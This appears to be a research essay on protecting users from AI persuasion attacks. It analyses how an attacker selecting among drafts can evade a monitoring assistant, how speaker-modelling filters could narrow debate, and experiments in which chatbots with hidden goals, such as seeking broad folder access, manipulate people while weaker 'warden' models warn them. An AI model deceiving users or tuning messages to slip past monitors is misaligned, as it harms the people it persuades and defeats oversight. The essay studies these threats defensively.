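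| | No message | Message, naive assistant | Message, assistant at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she opposes the tax | 50% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Assistant's estimate that her considered view is "oppose", if she opposes it | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| The same estimate, if she supports it | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Average estimate | 50% | 69.5% | 50% |

The bot moves the naive assistant by almost 20 points on average, and it doesn't move the other one at all.

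Even an assistant as capable as the attacker becomes less accurate. Its best guess about her considered view is right 80 percent of the time without the message and 62.5 percent of the time with it. Christiano notes that the assistant will know her judgement has become less informative, but it can't recover the lost information. An attacker could therefore use messages to make the assistant's guesses less reliable, even though it can't push them toward an answer of its choosing.

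Economists have found a similar drawback in models of selected evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) studies how a platform should divide attention between two camps when people see only a selected part of each camp's evidence. The right division removes the bias in the long run, but in one example the variance of the result is 25 percent higher than if people saw all the evidence, so they would need about a quarter more evidence to be equally sure.

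A more basic limitation is that the derivation protects the assistant's estimate but not the user's opinion. In the example, the user opposes the tax 82.5 percent of the time after reading the message, and she is the one who votes. The result helps her only if the assistant acts on her behalf or she listens when it tells her that her new opinion is poor evidence of what she would think on reflection.

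### How selection gives the attacker away

Dai had a less obvious attack in mind, close to case C. The attacker tells its AI to talk to Christiano, possibly for a very long time, to maximize the chance that he adopts some religion, ideology or moral theory and spreads it to his friends. The AI also tries not to set off his filters. Dai asked how the filters would distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about ethics, and challenged Christiano to give one sentence his assistant might say to him about it.

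Christiano analysed a simple version of this attack. For each message, the attacker comes up with a few things a person might plausibly say and sends the one that pushes the target furthest toward the attacker's conclusion. Any of these messages would be fine by itself, and a conversation made of randomly chosen ones would lead to a conclusion the target endorses. But the attacker always chooses in the same direction, so small errors add up. At first the defender can't tell chance from manipulation, but after a few messages it notices that the errors keep favouring the same conclusion.

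Some numbers show how fast this can happen. Suppose that honest messages on some question pull the user toward or away from a conclusion by amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker writes ten of them and sends the strongest. By a formula in Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the strongest of n such messages pulls by about

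(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

which is 1.54 when n is 10. One such message proves little, because about 6 percent of honest messages pull at least that hard. After four messages, however, the total pull is about 6.2. The total for four honest messages has a standard deviation of only 2, so an honest sender would get as far as 6.2 about once in a thousand conversations.

An assistant that knows about the selection can correct for it as well as raise an alarm. If the pull of each message reflects how strong the evidence is, the assistant can subtract the 1.54 that comes from selection. This gives a more precise reading than an unselected message would, because the strongest of ten messages varies less than a single random one, with a standard deviation of about 0.59 instead of 1. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection* that when the noise in the data follows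 a bell curve, a decision maker does better with the highest results from a larger sample than with the same number of random results, but that selection does harm for some other distributions.

People seem to be worse at this correction than the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment, based on an earlier version of the same model, in which one participant could select favourable data and another judged the result. The judges departed significantly from the theory, and the participants who selected the data always benefited from being able to do so. This is a reason to leave the correction to an assistant.

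A patient attacker is harder to notice. Suppose the assistant raises an alarm when the total pull exceeds twice the standard deviation for honest senders, a threshold of 4 for four letters and 20 for a hundred. About 2 percent of honest senders would set it off. An attacker that sends the best of ten drafts four times in a row would almost always set it off too. But suppose the attacker writes a hundred letters and picks the best of ten drafts for only six of them. Its total pull is then about 9.2 on average, 50 percent more than in the four-letter attack, yet it sets off the alarm only about one time in seven. The assistant can limit how fast such an attacker moves the user, but it can't stop the movement without accusing many honest senders.

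### When honest arguments point the same way

All of this assumes that honest messages on the question pull equally in both directions. Suppose instead that the attacker's conclusion is correct and most of the good arguments support it. An honest friend who writes whatever comes to mind might then also pull the user by about 1.5 per message, for a total of about 6 after four messages. The assistant would see nearly the same record as in the attack.

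The two records do differ in one respect. The strength of the honest friend's letters varies more, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with the attacker's 0.59, and an assistant could often detect this over about twenty letters. But an attacker that knows this can hide the difference. It can pick a strength at random, with the same variation as an honest friend's letters, and send whichever of its thousand drafts comes closest. Its pattern of pulls would then look almost exactly like the friend's.

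Christiano himself pointed out that a defender as capable as the attacker can tell which of two messages pushes people harder toward a conclusion, but it can't tell whether a message is surprisingly persuasive or whether good deliberation would lead to the same conclusion. The attacker can tell, because it has seen the drafts it didn't send.

He thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on things other people know but the user and her assistant don't, or when the assistant ought to defer to a process involving other people. Otherwise, the assistant could judge the arguments directly and explain their flaws without deciding whether anyone selected them. This seems largely right in case B. An assistant that can look up all ten facts about the housing tax doesn't need statistics about the campaign bot, although it still has to decide which facts are relevant.

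But the derivation of the simple case suggests that Christiano's exception covers many cases. Its first step requires that M tell the assistant nothing new about X. That step fails if a letter contains an argument the assistant hadn't thought of, because the attacker then knew something the assistant didn't. So strict parity holds only when the assistant could have given the user every good argument itself. People mostly talk to others because they hope to hear something that neither they nor their assistants already know.

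Dai goes further and objects that the correspondent's letters might well contain a false philosophical claim whose error neither the user nor her assistant can find. He thinks they could reliably find such errors only if someone had solved metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it ought to work, and could say which kinds of reasoning lead to true philosophical conclusions. Making the assistant more intelligent might not be enough by itself, because the correspondent could be equally intelligent and, though equally unable to check the claim, would only need to know that the argument persuades.

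Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, and considers it reasonably likely that AI systems can be good at philosophy even though answers to philosophical questions are generally impossible to verify. If they can, an assistant might find flaws in the letters that no human would find. That would help a great deal, but the user would have to take the assistant's word for the flaws, since she couldn't check its philosophy any better than the correspondent's.

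Christiano replied that he had misunderstood the attack. He had imagined people going about their ordinary business, whereas Dai was describing people who try to answer hard moral questions together while some of them sabotage the effort. None of them can find the answer alone, so they must all rely on information from people they can't fully trust. For that case, Christiano suggested that users tell their AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and that most moral deliberation wait until the dangerous period is over. He worried that people might keep arguing on the internet anyway and tell their assistants not to protect them.

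So the two men disagreed less than they first seemed to. Christiano's argument works well for an investor in case A and fairly well for a voter in case B. For the user in case C, he mainly offered a way to avoid the attack, which would require her to give up the letters.

### Filters that model the speaker

If the assistant could predict what an honest correspondent might say, it could perhaps make up for the missing drafts by writing its own and comparing the real letters with them. Dai suggested something like this while trying to imagine how Christiano's filter would work. Christiano's AI would model the range of things Dai would naturally say if nobody had compromised him. It would flag anything outside that range, or on its fringes, as possible evidence that an AI had changed Dai's mind and was now using him to change Christiano's.

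The model has to allow for honest changes of mind, since Dai might think about a question for a month and reach a new conclusion. If his views changed in a way the model didn't predict, his own AI might warn him that mentioning this would make Christiano's AI more suspicious and more likely to block him, and ask whether he still wanted to do it. Dai worries that many people would then keep quiet, and that humanity's moral progress would depend more on what the filters predict and let through than on what people think.

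A rough calculation shows how this could narrow a debate. Suppose that opinions on a moral question follow a bell curve, and that a filter blocks the most unusual 5 percent of messages. People learn to stay within the permitted range, and a year later the developers retrain the filter on the new messages. The standard deviation of the remaining opinions is about 13 percent smaller. If this happens every year and opinions form a new, narrower bell curve each time, the spread halves in five years, although the filter never blocks more than 5 percent of messages. Real opinions wouldn't narrow so regularly, and new ones would keep appearing. But a new moral idea is unusual almost by definition when someone first expresses it, and a filter trained on the speech of slave owners would have flagged an early abolitionist as suspicious.

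Better models would make the problem smaller, but Dai doubts that anyone knows how to build or check them. His essay *Some thoughts on metaphilosophy* (2019) compares philosophy to a computer that can keep revising its answers indefinitely. The computer may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer never knows whether its current answer is final. A machine-learning model trained to imitate the computer would have to reproduce its internal workings from its visible behaviour alone, and nobody could tell whether the copy was good enough or would eventually settle on different answers.

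The same essay divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and gradually changing how one does both in response to what one has heard. A model might learn to evaluate arguments from the many examples people have left. Dai thinks the other two activities would be very hard or impossible to learn, because there are too few examples of people proposing new ideas and nobody can observe the inner changes. A filter that had learned only to evaluate would judge next year's letters by the standards in its training data, and couldn't adjust for how an honest reader's standards should have changed by then.

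One reader of the essay suggested building increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against human reasoning that hadn't been used to build them. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could start to trust them. Dai thought this might work but called it much riskier than the other approaches he had described. The models could all fail on a class of philosophical problems that nobody had discovered yet, and so nobody would know to test.

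Mistakes in the early filters could also be hard to correct later. To improve a filter, people would have to discuss what it gets wrong, but they can't work together if they can't tell who sincerely wants a better filter and who is trying to weaken it for an attack. Dai concluded that a bad start could make failure permanent.

Christiano initially said that he was imagining a different kind of filter, one that would look directly at the effects of a message instead of judging whether the speaker was malicious or compromised. He later agreed that, for people trying to answer moral questions together, his proposal would look a lot like Dai's. He still thought that the assistant could often point to the flaw in a message without accusing the speaker of being compromised. That would be a much better filter, because an honest speaker could answer the criticism. But it works only when the assistant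 can find the flaw, and Dai's attack is designed for cases where it can't.

### What the simple case leaves out

Christiano listed three complications that separate his simple case from reality.

Nobody has a definition of the ideal deliberative process, and equally careful versions of it could lead the user to different judgements. The derivation holds for each version, so the correspondent can't steer the assistant's estimate of its result. But the correspondent can still try to influence which version the user, or the developers of her assistant, consider ideal. Christiano also suspects that idealized deliberation is something people do together. If so, the assistant can't define it as what the user would think if nobody wrote to her, because some of the letters are part of the process. He thinks the basic argument still holds in this case but becomes fuzzier.

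Real assistants also defer to their users by following instructions, rather than by treating what users say as evidence. In the simple case, the assistant hears that the user opposes the housing tax, takes the campaign bot into account, and arrives at 58 percent. But people generally want an AI system to accept their instructions and corrections. If the user tells her assistant to give £100 to the No campaign, an obedient assistant does so, whatever it has concluded about her considered view. The attacker then needs to influence only X′, which it can do. An assistant that followed its own estimate would be harder to attack through the user, but it would also override her whenever it decided that someone had misled her, even when it was wrong.

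Finally, other people's behaviour is evidence about X, and an attacker may know things about those people that the assistant doesn't. Suppose the user's oldest friend endorses the correspondent's moral theory. The assistant considers the friend's judgement reliable, so it raises its probability that the user would accept the theory on reflection from 50 to 80 percent. The correspondent knows that the friend has been receiving the same letters for a year and would have endorsed the theory whether or not it was sound. The endorsement is therefore worthless as evidence, and the correspondent can predict the 30-point rise. Christiano came to think this complication was probably what worried Dai.

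Despite all this, Christiano didn't consider the problem particularly hard in principle, though he thought it might still be too hard for civilization to cope with. He compared it to computer security, where people often know how to secure a system but still leave it open to attack through haste, expense or carelessness. He expected some people to protect themselves much better than others, and he expected those who were easiest to manipulate to lose their influence over the future for a while. He hoped they would often regain it later, for example through states that still cared about their welfare.

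The comparison fits case A better than case C. After a computer attack, investigators can usually agree that someone broke in, even if they find out late. But if the correspondent succeeds, the user, her friends and her assistant may never agree that anything went wrong.

### When the attacker has the advantage

Equal capability is an assumption, and an attacker has every reason to avoid an equally capable defender. Current AI systems already outmatch a user on her own, if the contests with expert humans that Clark (2026) calls definitive in *Import AI 462* are any guide. Her assistant may also be weaker than the attacker's, since she might pay for a cheap model while a government or a large company uses the best one available.

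More computing power lets the attacker write more drafts, but by the formula above, even a million drafts would raise the strongest draft's pull only from 1.54 to about 4.9. Stronger messages are also easier to detect for an assistant that predicts perfectly.

The greater danger is an attacker that can predict each message's effect better than the assistant can. Suppose the assistant's predictions correlate with the true effects at ρ, while the attacker knows both the true effects and what the assistant will predict. The attacker can then select messages for the part of their effect that the assistant doesn't foresee. If it chooses each message from n drafts, this unforeseen effect is √(1 − ρ²) times the effect of the strongest draft, and the assistant's predictions average zero, as they would for an honest sender.

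| Correlation ρ | Hidden pull per message, 10 drafts | Hidden pull per message, 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (parity) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.81 |

A defender that is nearly as good as the attacker therefore does much worse than one that is equally good. A correlation of 0.9 would be impressive for anyone predicting human opinions, but at that level an attacker with a thousand drafts can still hide almost as much pull as an undisguised attacker gets from ten. Finding out how quickly protection falls in practice will require testing monitors that are weaker than the attacker.

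The assistant may eventually notice that the user changes her mind more than it expected, and always in the same direction. It could tell her that these letters persuade her more than it can explain. This is useful to know, but it would also be true of letters from an excellent teacher who understands the subject better than the assistant.

Secrecy makes the mismatch worse. The attacker can test its drafts on a copy of the assistant, but the assistant never sees those drafts and doesn't know how many there were. If it assumes that each letter is the best of two, it subtracts a pull of 0.56 instead of the correct 1.54. It then mistakes the remaining 0.97 for genuine evidence, and after four letters the error adds up to almost 4. The reassuring result about selected data assumes that the decision maker expects the selection. The 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* treats uncertain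 and unexpected selection as separate cases.

An assistant that falls behind could become suspicious of everyone who chooses their words carefully, which would hurt honest senders. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a proposer who offers one policy from a collection to a responder who can't always tell whether it would harm her. If she is bad enough at telling, both sides do better when the proposer picks at random than when it picks strategically. The proposer may also gain by helping her judge the policies better. By the same reasoning, an honest correspondent might stop selecting which letter to send, or show the assistant every draft. Showing every draft would supply the comparison that Christiano said the defender lacks, if the assistant could verify that the drafts were real.

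Data is the advantage defenders could most easily match. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, calculates that at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations between people and an AI system. This is over 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. A company that makes defending assistants could buy the same data and learn to predict the same effects. It might even know its users better than an attacker does, because the assistant can read all of a user's correspondence, while the attacker usually sees only its own part. But the company couldn't tell from the data which changes of mind were mistakes.

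## Experiments with assistants that warn the user

Several research teams have built simple defending assistants and tested them on people. In the usual design, a person makes a decision with the help of a chatbot while a second AI model reads the conversation. If the second model detects something suspicious, it sends the person a private warning, but it can't block or rewrite the chatbot's messages.

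Warning the user is a reasonable way to protect her, because she can ignore a mistaken warning, whereas she would never see a message the assistant wrongly blocked. But warnings protect her only if they change what she does.

### Four decisions with a dishonest adviser

Wachowiak and colleagues asked each of their 120 participants to make four decisions while talking with a chatbot. Participants chose a fund (as in case A), hired one of two candidates, decided which folders a coding agent could open, and picked a business strategy to present to a board. The chatbot gave honest help in two of the four conversations, chosen at random, and in the other two it had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the person's entire home directory to build a simple website.

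Some participants also had a "warden", a model that could send them a short warning after each of the chatbot's messages. Its instructions were to look for false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims and growing pressure, and to stay silent if its concerns were speculative. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the attacker, Gemini 3 Flash.

The attacker succeeded in 65.4 percent of conversations without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The warden reduced the attacker's success rate by 45 percentage points for the fund, 39 for the folders, 38 for the business strategy and 19 for the hiring decision, though that last reduction could be due to chance. Honest and dishonest advice probably look most alike in the hiring scenario, since any adviser would discuss both candidates' weaknesses. A request for far more folders than a website needs is much easier to spot.

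To study wardens more cheaply, Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 conversations across 14 scenarios with language models playing the users. In the main comparison, a warden cut the attacker's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent. Much weaker wardens did nearly as well as strong ones. The attacker succeeded 13.5 percent of the time against a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8 percent against one as capable as the attacker.

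The content of the warnings seems to matter. In another set of simulations, the attacker's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only signal a risk. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect a person.

The result for weak wardens is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a weak warden can handle an attacker trying to evade it. The attacker's published instructions tell it to persuade the other party and don't mention a warden. Wachowiak and colleagues used ordinary commercial models for both roles and don't report training the attacker against the warden. An attacker that doesn't know about the warden has no reason to avoid the guilt trips and false deadlines the warden looks for. So the experiment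 doesn't show how much influence an attacker that knew about the warden could hide from a weaker one.

### What false alarms cost

When the chatbot was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. The warden raised false alarms about honest hiring and investment advice, and it objected when an honest coding agent asked to read the website's own folder to find a biography.

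Some of these alarms did little harm. In the folder scenario, people who refused access usually offered to upload the particular file or paste in the text. In the business scenario, the warden made people more likely to choose well when the chatbot was honest. Most of the harm came from the hiring and investment scenarios, where the user has to weigh trade-offs and an honest adviser naturally has an opinion.

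Whether 8.6 points is a high price depends on how many advisers are dishonest. Suppose that every wrong decision is equally bad. The warden prevents about 35 wrong decisions per hundred conversations with dishonest advisers and causes about 8.6 per hundred conversations with honest ones. If p is the share of advisers who are dishonest, the warden does more good than harm when

35p > 8.6(1 − p)

which is true if p is above about 20 percent. Half of the chatbots in the experiment were dishonest, so the warden was clearly worth having. But if only one adviser in twenty were dishonest, then in 1,000 conversations the warden would prevent about 18 wrong decisions and cause about 82. In the simulations, where the loss in honest conversations was 14.8 points, the threshold is about 40 percent.

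These thresholds are rough, because the 8.6 points come from a fairly small number of conversations and being cheated may well be worse than turning down good advice. A better warden would also raise fewer false alarms. Wachowiak and colleagues call false alarms the main obstacle to using wardens in practice, and they plan to train a model specifically as a warden. Still, a user who mostly talks to honest systems should care at least as much about the false alarms as about the 65.4 and 30.4 percent figures.

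### Resisting manipulation without recognizing it

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested when an assistant should warn people and how much it should ask of them. Its 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a presentation about social media. The chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative tactic in ten of its 28 replies, such as flattering the user, describing one hotel much more warmly than another, or claiming to remember the smell of the bread. A second model watched for these tactics, and an animated dog beside the chat barked when the model found one.

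The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. The table shows how often each group followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations.

| Help from the assistant | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the conversation, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
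| The same warnings, which people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings made a statistically significant difference. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that making people write a response would work best, because it would force them to stop and think. They found no clear gain from it, but with 30 people per group, they also couldn't show that it was worse than a dismissible warning.

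Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative. In every group, the median participant flagged none of the ten manipulative messages, and 80 percent of all participants never flagged one. People who got the dismissible warnings followed fewer recommendations, but they didn't flag significantly more messages or report more manipulation afterwards.

This may be partly an artefact of the flag, since someone who has just been warned about a message has little reason to flag it too. But it does suggest that a warning can help people who never decide that they are being manipulated, because they only have to look at the two hotels again. Without help, half of the participants chose the hotel with the lower rating and the higher price, compared with 13 percent with dismissible warnings.

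The hotel choice is the best evidence that the warnings improved decisions, because one option was worse on both price and rating. In eight of the ten decisions, participants only accepted or declined a suggestion, and a suggestion that follows a compliment may still be good. Some of the 18-point drop could come from people turning down good ideas. The dog also barked at about four of the 18 replies in which the script called for no manipulation. No group talked to an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much harm those false alarms do.

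### Recognizing manipulation without resisting it

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Throughout the conversation, some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

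The banner made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. But they came away about as sure that they had been in the right as people who saw no banner, and about as willing to apologize or make amends. A longer version, which added that such agreement harms relationships, did no better. (The effects on trust were also small, at most 0.18 standard deviations, and the data don't rule out an equally small effect on people's judgment of themselves.)

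Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found a similar result in online shopping. When a chatbot tried to sell sponsored products, 61.2 percent of shoppers chose one, compared with 22.4 percent of those who used an ordinary search page. An explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels helped more shoppers identify the products the chatbot was promoting, but only 35.1 percent did so correctly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that the labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's steering.

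I think the gap is understandable, because resisting manipulation requires knowing what to think or do instead, and people can judge a sender to be manipulative without knowing this.

The banner warned people that the chatbot might be wrong about their conflict, but it didn't explain how the other person saw it. A shopper who learns that a chatbot is promoting a blender still has only the chatbot's description of the blender. The warden, by contrast, told people to stick to their own calculation of expected returns or to share one file instead of a folder, so they could act on its advice without deciding whether the chatbot was manipulative.

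Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other explanations. Their labels didn't change how much people felt understood and cared for, and sycophancy may influence people through those feelings. People may also believe that flattery works on others but not on them. If so, a warning about the particular reply might work better than a banner about chatbots in general, but they didn't test such a warning.

### Warnings taken from the attacker's own plan

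DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues built to label manipulative tactics, had the largest effect in these experiments. In their study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, and it tried to steer them toward a harmful belief. On a 100-point scale, people moved 15.3 points toward that belief without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent reduction.

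After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM told people that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled each manipulative reply, and people could click to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Most people didn't confront the chatbot about its motives. Participants did so in fewer than one message in twenty, and disputed its advice about six times as often. About 40 percent of their messages showed no resistance at all.

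However, DISARM didn't have to detect anything, because it took its labels from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, stating which tactic and hidden aim it would use. Smith and colleagues had first tried a model that worked from the text alone, but its agreement with two human annotators was barely better than chance (a kappa of at most 0.106, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49).

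The experiment shows how much accurate warnings can help, and the pilot shows how far an assistant may be from producing them. An attacker won't share its plan. The correspondent in case C may not even have a plan that names a tactic, because its letters become so persuasive by being selected from many drafts.

### Warnings in ordinary conversations

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings in real conversations, where no script shows which replies are manipulative. For two weeks, 45 people used a browser extension while they talked to ChatGPT or Claude about whatever they liked. The extension had another company's model check each reply for problems such as false certainty, invented facts and flattery. It only recorded the findings in the first week, then showed them to users in the second.

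In the second week, the model flagged 43.9 percent of replies, mostly for minor problems. Of the warnings that users rated, they called about a third unhelpful. The number of false alarms is hard to determine because people disagree about what deserves a flag. The researchers labelled 100 conversations, then had an independent person label the same ones. That person agreed with them 71 percent of the time on whether a conversation contained any problem. The model agreed with the researchers 75 percent of the time.

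Nearly all users said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms. They challenged, corrected or fact-checked 10.8 percent of flagged replies when they could see the flags and 8.7 percent when they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also reported looking for other viewpoints less often in the second week, but this may be because their activities had changed.

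One user felt more comfortable trusting replies that the extension hadn't flagged. This is sensible if the assistant misses problems at random, but an attacker that tests its messages against the assistant will send the ones it doesn't flag. The user would then trust those messages more than if she had no assistant.

### Warnings about political persuasion

Two experiments come close to case B. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of a political issue, which for most of them was whether to allow denser housing. Some participants first read a short warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may then present only one side.

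The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about half. Telling them which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. Since the general warning is the same for every conversation, an assistant could show it without reading what the campaign bot writes.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar reduction in a study of 1,500 British adults and 60 policy issues. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points when a label told them it was an AI, which nearly everyone had already realized. When a notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. People who saw this notice argued back more in their heads. But a real campaign could lie about its instructions, so the researchers want such notices to be binding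 and open to audit.

Neither team tested whether people had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones, or only harder to persuade. In the housing tax example, the campaign bot's five true facts moved the user from 50 to 97 percent confident that the tax would do more harm than good. Suppose a warning halves that movement, leaving her at about 74 percent. If there are ten relevant facts, she should be at 50 percent, and the warning has cut her error from 47 points to 24. But if there are only seven, she should be at 89 percent, and the warning has increased her error from 8 points to 15. Both results would count as protection in either experiment.

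### What these trials measure

To run any of these trials, the researchers had to decide in advance what manipulation was and what would count as resisting it.

| Trial | Source of the warning | What counted as protection | Honest persuader for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | A model reading the conversation | Avoiding the choice the attacker wanted | Yes |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | A model reading the conversation | Declining recommendations that came with a scripted tactic | No |
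| Smith and colleagues | The attacker's own plan | Moving less toward a harmful belief | No |
| Orchinik and Rand | A fixed text | Moving less toward the chatbot's side | No |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The attacker's instructions | Moving less toward the chatbot's side | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A fixed banner | Feeling less in the right, and more willing to make amends | No |

This is a good way to study case A, where one fund is better for what the user wants. The evidence supports giving her an assistant, at least when the attacker doesn't know about it and dishonest advisers are common enough to justify the false alarms. The evidence would be stronger if the attacker could practise against the assistant and the participants had their own money at stake.

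For case B, the trials suggest that a simple warning can weaken a one-sided campaign. But in most of them, an assistant that persuaded people to ignore everything would get a perfect score. Only Wachowiak and colleagues could have detected such an assistant, because their participants also needed to accept good advice. A trial of case B would need the same kind of comparison, perhaps with a second chatbot that presented the best facts on both sides.

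None of the trials tests case C. The wardens looked for pressure and inconsistencies, which the correspondent's letters needn't contain. Most of the conversations took minutes, not months. Ibrahim and colleagues studied people's real moral conflicts, but they treated greater willingness to apologize as an improvement. Some of their participants may have had nothing to apologize for. In case C, nobody can say in advance which change of mind would be an improvement.

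### How to test case C

Researchers could still learn something about case C without knowing the right answer, by flipping a coin to decide which way an AI system tries to persuade each person. Suppose they recruit people who are unsure how much they owe to strangers and want to spend six months thinking about it. Each person exchanges letters with the system, which may use only true statements.

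For two thirds of the participants, the system writes many drafts and sends the one it predicts will move the reader furthest. A coin flip decides whether it argues for "we owe strangers a great deal" or "we owe them very little". For the other third, the same system sends a draft chosen at random. Half of each group also gets a defending assistant, and the system can test its drafts on a copy of that assistant.

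After six months, the researchers compare the people whom the system pushed in opposite directions. If their average views are 60 and 40 on a 100-point scale, the 20-point gap comes from the coin flip, not the merits of either position. A good assistant should shrink this gap. It should also leave people who received random drafts about as willing to change their minds as those without an assistant. An assistant that only makes people stubborn would fail this second test.

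Such a trial is feasible but expensive. If individual changes of opinion vary about as much as they did in the study by Smith and colleagues, which had a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 200 people in each of six groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the assistant had halved a 20-point gap. Participants would also have to consent to months of attempts to change their moral views. Asking for their consent would warn all of them about these attempts, and a warning of that kind halved political persuasion.

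The assistant could also close the gap by drawing everyone toward its own opinion. Suppose people who receive random drafts end up at 50 on average without an assistant and at 65 with one. The assistant may have shown them a good argument that the letters left out, or it may have steered them itself. The researchers could repeat the trial with assistants from several companies and see whether they all lead people to 65. Agreement would be mildly reassuring, but models trained on much the same text could share a bias.

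## Defences that do without a definition

Some defences don't start from a definition of manipulation. An assistant could answer every argument with one for the other side, or keep most messages from reaching its user. It would then not have to decide which messages were manipulative, so it would have less room to steer the user with its own opinions. Society could also make senders pay when a message turns out to have done harm.

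### Answering every letter

Dai asked the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah how to train an AI system to distinguish philosophy written to persuade from correct philosophy that happens to be very persuasive. Shah thought the assistant might not need to make that distinction. Suppose the user in case C gets a letter arguing that she owes strangers almost nothing. The assistant may not know how the correspondent chose it, but it probably knows some persuasive arguments the letter leaves out. It can say that the letter looks one-sided and offer her those arguments. Or it can tell her that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read this one.

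The warning about the other letter is clever because it teaches the user something about herself without accusing anyone. If she would believe whichever letter arrived, being convinced by this one is very weak evidence of what she owes to strangers. Shah conceded that his approach fails if the assistant knows of no counterarguments and is itself persuaded by the letter, but he saw no particular reason to expect that.

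Dai replied that people fall for bad counterarguments too. A capable assistant can probably find a persuasive reply to almost anything, including a sound letter, so it would give the same warning every time. Reading the replies is also risky, because if the user isn't careful, a bad one could convince her and leave her worse off than if she had read only the letter.

Shah's proposal works on subjects where the truth is much easier to defend than a falsehood. Suppose that half of the letters she receives have false conclusions, and that the assistant can write a convincing letter for the opposite side in 95 percent of those cases. If it can also do this for 90 percent of the letters with true conclusions, its warning raises the probability that a conclusion is false from 50 to only 51 percent. If it can do this for only 30 percent of them, the warning raises the probability to 76 percent.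 The proposal probably works in Case A, because it is hard to argue convincingly that a fund charges 1 percent when its documents say 3. It would probably help less with the question of what we owe to strangers, because philosophers have argued convincingly on both sides.

The assistant could improve the warning by counting only good counterarguments. But that requires judging which arguments are good, and the proposal was meant to avoid that.

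Dai also worried that a user's friends might be afraid to send her arguments if her assistant answers each one with a superhumanly persuasive case for the opposite. A friend who writes that the user has been unfair to her sister might only make her certain that she was right. The assistant could match the strength of its answer to the polish of the letter. It would then have to estimate how much optimization went into each letter, which takes us back to filters that model the speaker.

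Even perfectly matched replies can leave the user with the wrong level of confidence. In the housing tax example, five replies as strong as the campaign bot's five facts would return her to 50 percent. That is right if ten facts exist, but if only seven do, she should be at 89 percent, and the assistant has kept her from learning something true.

The user may not weigh the replies at all. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish changing a moral judgement because an AI system's reasons are convincing from changing it out of deference to the system. Being convinced by reasons can help people grow morally, while deference can prevent or even reverse that growth. If the user tends to defer, she might reject a letter merely because her assistant objected to it.

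### Two AI systems before a judge

A fairer arrangement gives both sides an equally capable advocate and lets a person judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such debates as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer unaided. Two copies of a model take turns defending their own answer and attacking the other's. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the copy that won. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

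In case A, one system might recommend the high-fee fund because its returns make up for the fee. The other might reply that this was true in only two of the past ten years. The first system then has to accept that or dispute it, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking ten numbers. She needs to understand only the last point on which the two systems disagree, not the whole comparison.

Dai notes that arguments, counterarguments and the replies to those form a tree that grows exponentially. If every claim has three serious objections, a ten-round exchange can go 59,049 ways. A debate follows only one of them, but if both sides always choose their best move, that one may be enough to show which side is right, provided that the judge can tell at the end.

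That condition is demanding because the honest side has to find the flaw in a false argument and reduce it to something the judge can check, and the judge's mistakes must not systematically favour falsehoods.

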